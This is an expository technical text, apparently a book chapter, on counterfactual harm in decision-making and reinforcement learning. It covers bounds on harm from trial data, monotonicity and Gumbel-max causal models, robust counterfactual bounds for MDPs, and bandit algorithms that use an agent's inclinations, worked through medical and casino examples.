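A model that predicts what generally follows an action is enough to estimate expected signed regret, because expected signed regret is a difference between two averages. A learner can obtain these averages by trying each action, or from records of other people's actions under conditions that Yang and colleagues set out for robots. Those people must not have relied on relevant information missing from the records, and they must sometimes have taken each action the learner wants to compare.

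The other quantities require more knowledge.

| Quantity | What the learner must know |
|---|---|
| Expected signed regret | The average outcome of each action |
| Expected hindsight regret | To rank actions, only the averages; to find its size, how the outcomes of all actions combine in the same case |
| Expected one-sided regret | How often each pair of outcomes, one under the action and one under the default, occurs in the same case |
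| Direct harm | Also how the outcome would change if some of the action's effects stayed as they were |

The gradients of REINFORCE Look Back also depend only on averages, so any SCM that fits the MDP is good enough for them.

### How much harm two survival rates allow

Let h be the share of all patients who die with treatment 2 but would have lived without it. The survival rates of 50% and 80% then determine the other three shares.

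| Without treatment | With treatment 2 | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | Dies | h |
| Lives | Lives | 0.5 − h |
| Dies | Dies | 0.2 − h |
| Dies | Lives | 0.3 + h |

No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.2. Every value in this range gives survival rates of exactly 50% and 80%, so enrolling more patients in a trial does not narrow the range.

The same table applies to treatment 1, which also has a survival rate of 80%. Each treatment could have any harm from 0 to 0.2, whatever the harm of the other, so a trial cannot show which of them is more harmful. More generally, if the default succeeds with probability pᵣ and the action with probability pₐ, then

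max{0, pᵣ − pₐ} ≤ harm ≤ min{pᵣ, 1 − pₐ}

Sometimes this range is enough for a decision. If λ is below 1.5, treatment 2 is worth more than 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 for every possible h, so the agent should use it rather than leave the patient untreated. If a treatment cures 99% of patients, it can harm at most 1% of them.

A cautious designer might penalise the largest harm the data allow, but treatments 1 and 2 would tie again. The worst-case value of an action always rises with its success rate, so the agent would rank all actions other than the default by success rate alone. The penalty would only make it require a higher success rate before departing from the default. With λ = 3, it would leave patients untreated unless some treatment cured more than 87.5% of them.

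### Narrowing the range with more data

The range shrinks if researchers record more about each patient. Suppose they later test stored blood samples from everyone in the trial for the allergy. They find that all the allergic patients given treatment 2 died, while half of the untreated allergic patients lived. The formula then gives a harm of exactly 0.5 among allergic patients. Among the others it gives 0, because none of them die with treatment 2. Allergic patients are a fifth of the total, so h = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, without assuming that allergy and robustness are independent. The range is narrow for any group of patients in which we can predict at least one of the two outcomes almost with certainty.

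Records of ordinary practice can help too, even if they do not show why some patients took the treatment. In 2000, Tian and Pearl showed how to combine such records with trial data. Suppose half of all patients choose treatment 2, and all of them live. The other half decline it, and 80% of them live.

1. The trial shows that 80% of all patients would live if everybody took treatment 2.
2. The patients who choose it account for 50 of those 80 percentage points. The other 30 must come from the patients who decline it, so 60% of that half would live with the treatment.
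3. Those who decline therefore have a survival rate of 80% without treatment 2 and would have 60% with it. By the formula, it would harm between 20% and 40% of them.
4. It harms none of those who choose it, since they all live. So h is between 0.1 and 0.2.

If only 20% of the patients who declined had lived, the same steps would put h between 0 and 0.1, even with identical trial results. The records add information because the patients' choices depend on something that also affects how they respond. If the two groups were alike, both would have the trial's survival rates, and the range would remain 0 to 0.2. The method also assumes that the trial and the records cover the same kind of patient.

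### Assuming that a better treatment harms nobody

Without such data, designers must make an assumption. The simplest is monotonicity, which applies when there are two actions and two outcomes. Under this assumption, the action with the higher success rate never does worse than the other in any individual case. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe it as plausible but untestable.

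Monotonicity makes harm identifiable by setting it to the lowest value in its range, max{0, pᵣ − pₐ}. For treatment 2 this is 0, although in the original SCM the treatment kills 10% of patients who would have lived. The assumption therefore assigns zero to the harm the penalty was supposed to prevent. Every action at least as good as the default on average gets zero harm, and any worse action gets harm equal to its expected signed regret. A learner could calculate both values from averages.

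Monotonicity still holds for some actions, including treatment 1 in the example. Data can sometimes refute the assumption. In the hospital described above, treatment 2 raises the overall survival rate but would lower it from 80% to 60% among patients who decline it, so it must harm some of them.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software for which the assumption is more credible. The software gives an expert a short list of possible answers, such as diagnoses, and the expert must choose from it. It harms a patient if the expert would have been right without the list but is wrong with it. This can happen when the list omits the correct diagnosis, or when the list includes it but the expert chooses another.

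Their version of monotonicity rules out the second case by assuming that an expert who would find the correct answer in a longer list still finds it when wrong answers are removed. Suppose an expert working alone is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the list omits the correct diagnosis in 5 of those 80. The rate of harm is then exactly 5%. Designers can calculate this from the expert's unaided answers and the lists before anyone uses the software.

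Straitouri and colleagues also use a weaker assumption that an experiment can test, which is that removing wrong answers does not lower the experts' success rate. Some experts may do worse under this assumption, as long as at least as many do better. If the list contains the correct diagnosis in 15 of the 20 cases that the expert gets wrong alone, the software can help in at most 15 cases. Under the assumption, it can then cause at most 15 errors when the correct diagnosis is on the list, so the total harm is between 5% and 20%. In data from two studies of human predictions, the researchers found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

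### More than two outcomes

In most MDPs, an action can lead to many different states, so monotonicity does not apply. Oberst and Sontag illustrate this with an example that has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under action a | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability under action b | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose the mechanism draws a random number between 0 and 1. It divides the interval into one segment for each outcome, in order, with each segment's length equal to that outcome's probability. Action a leads to outcome 2 if the number is between 0.25 and 0.5, and for those numbers action b would have led to outcome 3. But if the mechanism puts the segments in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, action b would have led to outcome 4. Both mechanisms give the probabilities in the table, so no experiment can distinguish between them.

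The first mechanism seems odd because switching from a to b turns outcome 2 into outcome 3, even though the switch leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged and makes outcome 3 less likely. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that excludes this. If we observed outcome i, another action could have led to a different outcome j only if switching to that action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. In the example, the factors are 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so outcome 2 could have become 4 but not 3.

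They also propose the Gumbel-max SCM, a model that satisfies the condition. For each possible outcome, the model adds a random bonus to the logarithm of its probability, and the outcome with the highest total occurs. Drawing the bonuses from a Gumbel distribution ensures that every outcome occurs with the right probability. To answer a counterfactual question, we infer which bonuses are compatible with what happened and reuse them with the other action's probabilities.

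This works for any MDP with discrete states and requires no data beyond the transition probabilities. Oberst and Sontag applied it to a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They looked for recorded episodes in which a learned policy would probably have produced a very different outcome, for a doctor to review. The review exposed dangerous assumptions in the policy even when a standard evaluation was too optimistic.

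But when there are only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity. The Gumbel-max SCM therefore gives treatment 2 a harm of 0, and an agent that used it to penalise harm would still be indifferent between treatments 1 and 2.

### Bounds for decision processes

A learner can calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probability over all the SCMs that fit, instead of relying on one. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) do this for MDPs with known transition probabilities in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*. They treat each value of the noise as a list giving the next state for every combination of state and action. An SCM assigns a probability to each list, so they search for the assignments that minimise and maximise the counterfactual probability while still giving the right transition probabilities.

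The number of lists grows too fast for a direct search. With 10 states and 4 actions, each list has 40 entries with 10 possible values each, so there are 10⁴⁰ lists. Lally and colleagues prove that short formulas give the exact result of the search. The bounds for any state-action pair depend only on the transition probabilities of that pair and of the pair that occurred.

Without further assumptions, these bounds are often too wide to be useful. In the treatment example, the probability that a patient who died with treatment 2 would have lived untreated is h/0.2, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Loose bounds also get wider over time. If the probability of staying on a certain path is between 0.8 and 1 at each step, the probability of still being on it after ten steps is between 0.11 and 1.

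Lally and colleagues therefore consider only SCMs that satisfy both counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Counterfactual monotonicity requires that the observed outcome be no less likely in the counterfactual case than it ordinarily would be there, and that an outcome that could have occurred but did not be no more likely. They add this condition because the Gumbel-max SCM can violate it. Suppose a system could have moved to state 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it moved to state 1. From a different starting point, it would ordinarily move to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6.

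| Method | Counterfactual probability of state 2 |
|---|---|
| All SCMs that fit | 0 to 1 |
| Gumbel-max SCM | 0.65 |
| SCMs that also satisfy both conditions | 0.6 |

The Gumbel-max figure is higher than 0.6 because the observation makes large bonuses for states 0 and 2 less likely, and smaller bonuses overcome state 2's advantage less often. Lally and colleagues find the higher figure implausible because the system could have moved to state 2 and did not.

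Their conditions have the same drawback as ordinary monotonicity. Withholding treatment 2 multiplies the probability of death by 2.5 and the probability of survival by 0.625. By counterfactual stability, every patient who died with treatment 2 would also have died without it. Both bounds on harm are then 0, because the conditions exclude every SCM in which treatment 2 kills someone who would have lived without it. These assumptions may be sensible for explaining why a robot took a wrong turn, but designers should not use them to certify that an action is harmless.

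Lally and colleagues use the bounds to find policies that would have earned the most reward in the worst case. In their tests on several MDPs, these policies were more robust to uncertainty about the causal model than policies based on the Gumbel-max SCM. The calculation was also 4 to 251 times faster.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) drop the assumption that the learner knows the transition probabilities exactly in a follow-up, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. Each probability now lies in an interval estimated from data, and the bounds cover every MDP within these intervals and every SCM that fits such an MDP and satisfies the two conditions. The bounds are exact in all but one case, where they may be wider than necessary.

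The treatment example shows how the two kinds of uncertainty differ. A trial with 100 patients in each group would put the survival rate at roughly 72–88% with treatment 2 and 40–60% without it. Without the two conditions, the harm could then be anything from 0 to 0.28. A larger trial would lower the upper limit towards 0.2, but no trial could lower it below 0.2.

Lally and colleagues use the new bounds to find the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to a good enough result under every model considered. For instance, the estimated probabilities might imply that changing one dose would have saved a sepsis patient, while other models that fit the data imply that the patient would have died anyway. In experiments in several environments, the method found small sets of changes that would have improved the outcomes of poor policies, and these findings held under both kinds of uncertainty.

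### Assuming a correlation

For outcomes on a numerical scale, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a harm penalty that depends on an assumed correlation ρ between a patient's two outcomes. The paper models this correlation with a Gaussian copula, a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint distribution, and recommends trying a range of plausible values for ρ.

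Suppose a treatment has a mean outcome of 1 and the reference treatment has a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. If ρ is the correlation between one patient's two outcomes, their difference has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2ρ), and the harm rate is Φ(−1/√(2 − 2ρ)). The agent values the treatment at 1 minus 4 times the harm rate, and the reference at 0.

| Correlation | Harm rate | Value of the treatment | Expected harm |
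|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3% | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 24% | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| −0.9 | 30% | −0.22 | 0.38 |

The agent chooses the treatment in the first two cases and the reference in the last, though the records would look the same in all three. The decision changes at a correlation of about −0.1, so a doctor does not need to know ρ exactly if they are confident that patients who do well on one treatment tend to do well on the other. That confidence would be reasonable if the outcome depended mainly on how ill patients were to begin with, but less so if the two drugs worked on different variants of a disease.

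Varying the correlation does not cover every possible harm rate, however. With a Gaussian copula, the harm rate in this example is at most 31%, at a correlation of −1. But the same two distributions also fit a treatment that leaves almost 62% of patients very slightly worse off and the other 38% better off by about 2.6 points each. Expected harm is easier to bound, since correlations from −1 to 1 cover its whole possible range of 0 to 0.40. This is a reason to penalise expected harm instead of the harm rate if the pairing of outcomes is uncertain.

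### Inverting a learned model

Designers may not want to choose a copula or an SCM by hand, particularly if the outcomes are images. They can instead recover the noise by running a learned generative model backwards, as Kim and colleagues did in the dinosaur game and Yang and colleagues propose for robots.

Training such a model to predict outcomes accurately does not ensure that its counterfactuals are right. In the example with means of 1 and 0, let the noise ε be standard normal, and let the reference outcome be ε. These two models of the treatment fit equally well:

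- outcome = 1 + ε
- outcome = 1 − ε

Suppose a patient receives the treatment and has an outcome of 0. In the first model, ε was −1, so the patient would have had an outcome of −1 under the reference, and the treatment helped. In the second, ε was 1, so the treatment made the patient worse off. The treatment harms nobody in the first model and 31% of patients in the second.

Yang and colleagues add a round-trip check to training. The model predicts the outcome of another action, infers the noise from this predicted outcome, and should recover the noise it started with. This keeps the noise from depending on the action, but both models above would pass the check. We could exclude the second by requiring the outcome to rise with the noise under every action. Patients would then have the same rank under both treatments, which amounts to a correlation of 1. Like monotonicity, this requirement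 selects the lowest expected harm the data allow.

The simpler method from the boat example, which adds an average difference to the observed outcome, has a related weakness. Yang and colleagues show that its mean squared error equals the variance of the individual effects. If we score survival as 1 and death as 0, that variance is 0.21 + 2h for treatment 2, so the error grows with h, the unknown share of patients the treatment harms.

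Inversion should be more reliable when the effects of the noise are visible. In the dinosaur game, the next image shows where the obstacles are, and they would have been there whatever the dinosaur did. A patient's death gives much less information about how she would have responded to another drug.

### Learning a causal model from many environments

An agent might also acquire causal knowledge by learning to do well in many different environments. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that such an agent must, in one sense, acquire this knowledge. If an agent has low policy regret after each of a large set of changes to its environment, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment.

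The changes are local interventions, which alter one variable regardless of the others, for example by fixing its value or moving an object a set distance. Several interventions can also occur, each with a certain probability. The agent knows which change occurred but may get no practice in the new environment, like a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular drug.

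We can infer probabilities from a program's choices. Suppose a program labels scans as showing a tumour or not, scores 1 for each correct label, and has no other information about the scans. It should answer "tumour" if more than half of the scans show one. Now suppose we add tumours to a random fraction q of the scans. If a fraction p had tumours at first, then a fraction q + (1 − q)p have them now. If the program switches its answer at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to recover the direction of each causal link and the probability of each variable given its direct causes.

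The theorem applies to almost all environments that meet its assumptions. For agents with small regret, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret after such changes. The proof covers only decisions that do not influence the environment, such as diagnoses, so it excludes most reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended.

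They offer the result partly as a reply to critics who think causal definitions of harm are impractical because causal models are hard to learn. If capable agents have to learn such models anyway, designers could use those models to calculate harm. However, the reconstructed model is a causal Bayesian network, which predicts the effects of every intervention but does not specify the joint distribution of an individual's outcomes under different actions. If the network contains only the treatment and survival, it is the same for every h from 0 to 0.2.

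Adding robustness and allergy to the network would solve this in principle. Together they determine what happens to a patient with or without treatment 2, so their joint distribution would determine h. But an agent could make perfect decisions after any local intervention on either factor without learning that distribution. Survival without treatment depends only on how many patients are robust, and survival with treatment 2 depends only on how many are allergic, so the agent doesn't need to know how many are both.

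This example is one of the rare exceptions the theorem allows. If the allergy also slightly affected untreated patients, a perfect agent's choices would reveal how often the two factors occur together. The choices of an agent with some regret might not reveal this, because a slight effect would rarely change its decision.

### Inferring harm from an agent's behaviour

An inspector who cannot examine an agent's internal model might try to infer from the agent's behaviour how much harm the model predicts. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study what an inspector can learn from behaviour. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to some SCM, and that this SCM correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the inspector observes the agent.

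Even the agent's future choices may be impossible to predict. In their main example, a program chooses between two treatments for patients, 40% of whom have high blood pressure. The program then moves to a group of patients whose blood pressure is always high because of another drug. Two SCMs that agree about everything the inspector has seen give these success rates in the new group:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
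|---|---|---|
| First SCM | 20% | 80% |
| Second SCM | 80% | 40% |

The program will choose B if it uses the first SCM and A if it uses the second. Observing the program in more environments can narrow the possibilities. If the inspector knows that the causes of blood pressure will change but not how, the inspector cannot rule out either choice.

Bellot and colleagues also give bounds on the counterfactual harm that the agent's SCM implies, but their formula does not match their definition of harm. If 50% of patients recover under the default and 80% under the action, the formula gives a range of 30% to 50%, which is the possible share of patients who would recover either way. Subtracting this share from the 50% who recover under the default gives the correct range for harm, 0% to 20%.

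Two agents could therefore treat every patient identically even though their models imply different amounts of harm. One model might imply that treatment 2 kills nobody who would have lived untreated, and the other that it kills a fifth of all patients, all of whom would have lived untreated. The inspector could not tell the agents apart, because both maximise expected utility and harm does not affect their choices.

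The choices of an agent that penalises harm would reveal more about its causal model. Suppose λ is 1, and we offer the agent a choice between treatment 2 and another drug that is harmless according to its model. If the agent is indifferent when the other drug cures 70% of patients, then 0.8 − h = 0.7, so h must be 0.1 in its model. We would still need evidence beyond the survival rates, such as the blood tests for the allergy, to check that figure.

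## When the agent's own inclination carries information

An agent's choices can also provide information about the case it is deciding. Suppose doctors prescribe an expensive drug mostly to wealthy patients, who eat better and would often recover without it. Even if nobody records a patient's wealth, the doctor's first impulse to prescribe the drug is evidence that the patient is wealthy. Wealth is then an unobserved confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome.

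*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) proposes the regret decision criterion as a way to use such clues. Before acting, the agent notes what it is inclined to do. It then checks whether another action would do better on average, given that inclination.

### A casino that exploits impulses

In Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee's version of the casino example, from their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, gamblers choose between two slot machines, one blinking and one quiet. Sober gamblers prefer the quiet machine and drunk gamblers prefer the blinking one, but they don't know this about themselves. The casino uses sensors to detect who is drunk and adjusts the chance of winning accordingly.

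| Gambler | Blinking machine | Impulse | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 2 | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | 1 | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | 2 | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | 1 | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

The four rows are equally likely, so three ways of playing give three different averages:

- Following the impulse wins (10 + 10 + 20 + 20)/4 = 15% of the time.
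- Choosing at random wins 30% of the time.
- Going against the impulse wins (50 + 50 + 40 + 40)/4 = 45% of the time.

The law requires the machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. Inspectors send gamblers to machines at random, find that each machine pays out exactly 30% of the time, and approve the casino. But its ordinary customers win only 15% of the time.

### The regret decision criterion

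Let i be the action the agent is inclined to take. The criterion selects the action a with the highest value of

E[U(a, ε) given i]

For a gambler inclined towards machine 1, this value is 0.15 for machine 1 and 0.45 for machine 2, so he should switch. With the impulse as the reference action, the expected signed regret of switching is 0.15 − 0.45 = −0.30. Once i is known, the reference is fixed, so minimising signed regret is again the same as maximising expected utility, and the improvement comes from the information in i.

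The question is counterfactual because it combines what the gambler was about to do with the result of doing something else. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) calls this a what-if question. For example, a hockey player who passed might ask what would have happened if she had taken a shot instead. If she also takes into account that her team failed to score, she is asking a hindsight question. Answers to what-if questions are enough for the regret decision criterion, but counterfactual harm depends on the answers to hindsight questions.

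### Why a randomised trial misses the best policy

When inspectors assign gamblers to machine 1 at random, the half who were already inclined to choose it win 15% of the time and the other half win 45% of the time, for an average of 30%. The same is true of machine 2. Randomisation prevents hidden factors from biasing the comparison, but a trial that does not record gamblers' inclinations also loses the information they carry about those factors.

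Records of ordinary play do not help by themselves either, since both machines pay out 15% of the time. But the two sources together are enough to find p, the success rate on machine 1 of gamblers inclined towards machine 2. Since 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × p = 30%, p is 45%. The earlier hospital example used the same subtraction to combine a trial with records of patients' choices.

The subtraction fails with three machines. A trial of machine 1 then averages over gamblers inclined towards each of the three, but the records give the rate only for those inclined towards machine 1. That leaves one equation, which isn't enough to find the separate rates for the other two groups.

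Records and trials can also rank the options in opposite orders. In a second example from Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, gamblers who choose machine 1 win 40% of the time and those who choose machine 2 win 15%. In a trial, machine 2 does slightly better, winning 37.5% of the time against 35% for machine 1. The best policy is again to go against the impulse. Gamblers inclined towards machine 1 win 60% of the time on machine 2, and those inclined towards machine 2 win 30% of the time on machine 1, for an average of 45%.

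### Interrupting the choice

A learner can also measure these rates directly. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee call the method counterfactual randomisation:

1. Stop the agent just before it acts, and record what it was about to do.
2. Choose an action at random and carry it out.
3. Store the outcome under that pair of inclination and action.
4. After enough trials, take the action with the highest average outcome for the current inclination.

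If the agent changes its mind while deliberating, only its last inclination before the interruption counts.

This works because the inclination comes before the action, so the learner can observe it, try any action and see the result. But harm to an individual depends on the outcomes of two actions, and the learner can observe only one of them, even if it interrupts the choice. Among gamblers inclined towards machine 1, for example, the learner can find out that 15% win if they stay and 45% win if they switch. The share who lose by switching and would have won by staying could still be anything from 0 to 15%. It is 0 if both machines compare the same random number with their own chances of winning, and 8.25% if each machine draws its own number.

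### What ordinary bandit learners lose

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains that each action in an ordinary bandit is an intervention, do(a). A standard algorithm compares the average rewards of these interventions. In the casino, both averages are 30%, so the algorithm wins 30% of the time however long it learns. Going against the impulse would earn an average of 0.15 more per round. The algorithm's policy regret, measured against the best policy that uses the inclination, therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds (linear regret).

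Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee state that in some environments every algorithm that ignores the agent's inclination loses at least 0.5 per round. The loss in the casino is smaller, but an environment with a loss of 0.5 is easy to construct. Suppose one of two machines always pays out, the other never does, and a hidden coin toss decides which is which. If gamblers always feel inclined towards the losing machine, a gambler who goes against this inclination always wins, while an algorithm that ignores it wins half the time.

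To avoid this loss, they adapt the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which gives each action an optimistic estimate and takes the action with the highest one. Their version runs a separate copy of UCB for each inclination. The estimate for a pair of inclination and action is

average reward + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the pair, and δ gets smaller each time the inclination recurs. The second term is large for pairs the algorithm has rarely tried, which encourages it to explore them. With K actions and T rounds, the regret is at most a constant times K√(T log T), so the average loss per round tends to zero. The price is that the algorithm has to learn K² averages instead of K.

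Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested the idea with Thompson sampling, which draws a success rate for each action from the current posterior distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. They compared three versions over 1,000 rounds and averaged the total regret over 1,000 repetitions.

| Version of Thompson sampling | Regret in the casino | Regret in the second example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.5 | 83.6 |
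| Treats the inclination as context | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Causal Thompson sampling | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The first figure is almost exactly the predicted 0.15 × 1,000 = 150. The causal version keeps separate beliefs for each pair of inclination and action, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes. It also starts with records of ordinary play, which show how often gamblers win when they follow each inclination, so the algorithm mainly has to learn what happens when they go against it. But most of the improvement comes from recording the inclination.

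Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee repeated the casino test with UCB, and again the version that used inclinations had much lower regret. They argue that an inclination differs from an ordinary context because it exists only if somebody forms an intention that the algorithm can intercept. A patient's age is the same whoever makes the decision. This difference matters for collecting the data, but once the inclination is recorded, the algorithm uses it just as it would use the patient's age.

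### Repeated decisions

The same approach works for sequences of actions. In the shop described at the start, profit depends on two hidden factors, each occurring on 10% of days. The automated policy, which sees only the stockroom, earns 1 if both or neither occur and nothing otherwise, so it averages 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 a day.

The manager's intended order depends on the stock and the first factor. Software that always does the opposite of what the manager intends therefore fails only when the second factor occurs, and it earns 0.9 a day. With γ = 0.9, this raises the return from 8.2 to 9.

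In a simulation with 5,000 episodes of ten days each, a standard algorithm's regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes, while the regret of a version that intercepted the manager's intentions grew less than proportionally. At a loss of 0.08 a day, the standard algorithm would lose at least 4,000 over the whole simulation.

The shop then has to keep its manager, even though the software overrules every decision. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe this as a trade-off between autonomy and performance, and calculate the best policies when the software may consult the manager only a limited share of the time. If that share is 10%, the shop can earn 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.828 a day. In their simulations, rewards rose towards the best possible level as they relaxed the limit. This assumes the manager keeps forming intentions in the same way, but a manager who knows the software will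 do the opposite might start to intend something else.

### Are a program's choices opaque to itself?

A program's designers can record everything that goes into its choices, whereas gamblers do not know why they prefer one slot machine to another. Schulte and Poupart argue that a reinforcement learner that learns from its own actions is "transparent to itself", so no hidden factor can influence both its actions and its rewards.

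A program computes its choice from its observations, its memory and perhaps some random numbers. If a camera shows the program that a gambler is drunk, the learner can use the image directly. Without one, the program's choice cannot depend on drunkenness. Either way, the choice adds no information once the learner knows what the program observed. Schulte and Poupart prove that ordinary conditional averages then give both the effects of actions and the answers to what-if questions. Hindsight questions still need a causal model, so knowing what the program observed isn't enough for the learner to determine how much harm an action causes.

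This is a good objection to using the casino as a model of standard reinforcement learning, but it assumes that the learner uses everything the program used. If the training data keep only a summary of each camera image, the program's choice may carry information the summary leaves out.

### Learning from other people's decisions

The objection fails when an agent learns from records of people who knew things that the records omit. In an example from Schulte and Poupart, a hockey player shoots only if she is healthy and close to the goal. She scores if she is healthy, close to the goal and facing an injured goalkeeper. Half of all players and half of all goalkeepers are healthy. The coach sees where each player is but not whether she is healthy.

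In the coach's records, half of the shots from close range led to a goal, because only healthy players took them. If the coach ordered every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter would score. An agent trained on the records would therefore expect twice as many goals as it would get. Similarly, a self-driving car might learn from drone recordings that do not show the brake lights the human drivers were reacting to.

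Such records do not always mislead. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned from games between human experts. The whole board is visible in Go, so the records contained all the relevant information about each position.

The regret decision criterion would help the coach, who could first ask each player near the goal whether she wants to shoot. Those who say yes are healthy and score half the time, while the others would never score, so the best policy here is to follow each player's inclination.

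Learning what happens when people act against their inclinations requires overruling some people. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi object in *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) that overruling patients or doctors is often impossible or unethical. They study algorithms that only recommend a treatment and then observe which one the patient takes.

That information can mislead a learner into doing harm. Suppose a treatment lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.25. Half the patients are rich, have a wellbeing of 1 without the treatment, and always take it. The others are poor, have a wellbeing of 0 without it, and take it only if the algorithm recommends it.

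If the algorithm attributes each outcome to the treatment the patient actually took, untreated patients average 0, while treated patients average at least 0.25 because they include the rich. The algorithm will therefore keep recommending the treatment, which will leave every poor patient worse off. If it instead attributes outcomes to its own recommendations, recommending the treatment averages 0.25 and not recommending it averages 0.375, so it learns to stop recommending the treatment.

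Ignoring what patients do is safe in this sense, but it can waste useful information. Della Penna and colleagues combine several ways of assigning credit so the algorithm can learn which works best. In simulations based on data from a trial of stroke treatments, their two algorithms saved 8.9 and 9.2 more patients than random assignment, compared with 7.9 more for the best algorithm that ignored compliance.

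### What this does for harm

Using inclinations can reduce harm when it helps the learner find a treatment with a better average outcome. For example, treatments 1 and 2 both have a survival rate of 80%. Suppose doctors notice some unrecorded sign of the allergy and are inclined to give treatment 2 only to patients who are not allergic. A learner that interrupts their choices will find that treatment 2 saves all the patients they were inclined to give it to and none of the others. It will give the others treatment 1, which saves 80% of them. The overall survival rate rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96%, and the harm falls from 10% to 0.

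But if the doctors' inclinations are unrelated to the allergy, both treatments still save 80% of patients in each group. The criterion places no extra weight on losses, so the learner has no reason to avoid treatment 2.

A designer could apply a harm penalty separately for each inclination, with the intended action as the default. In the casino, switching machines could cause a harm of up to 0.15, so its value would be at least 0.45 − 0.15λ, compared with 0.15 for following the impulse. If λ is below 2, the agent should switch whatever the true harm is. If λ is larger, the decision may depend on how the two machines' outcomes pair up, which the designer cannot learn by interrupting gamblers.
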